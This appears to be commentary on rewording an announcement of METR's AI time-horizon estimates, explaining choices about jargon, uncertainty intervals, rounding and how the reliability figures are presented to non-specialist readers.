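The new version drops the phrase "50% time horizon" because many readers don't know what it means and could mistake it for how long a model can run. "Starts to fail more often than it succeeds" conveys the success rate in ordinary words, and nobody can remove it without removing the claim. The new version also specifies whose hours these are, so an experienced programmer is less likely to compare them with a day spent on familiar code.

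The interval is now in the main claim instead of in brackets, and the best guess is in the second sentence, next to the reason for doubting it. Rounding both makes them look less precise, which is appropriate for such an uncertain estimate. Specialists who need the exact figures can find them in a table below.

The last sentence replaces the 80% horizon of 27 minutes with a failure rate, which is a plainer warning about reliability. It includes "probably" because analysts disagree about the 80% horizons.

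Someone determined to exaggerate could still quote the 20 hours, the weakest figure in the announcement. The Decoder reported that METR thought the top of the interval was probably noise. METR could leave that figure out and say only that the horizon is "probably more than 2 hours", but readers would then not know how much longer it might be.
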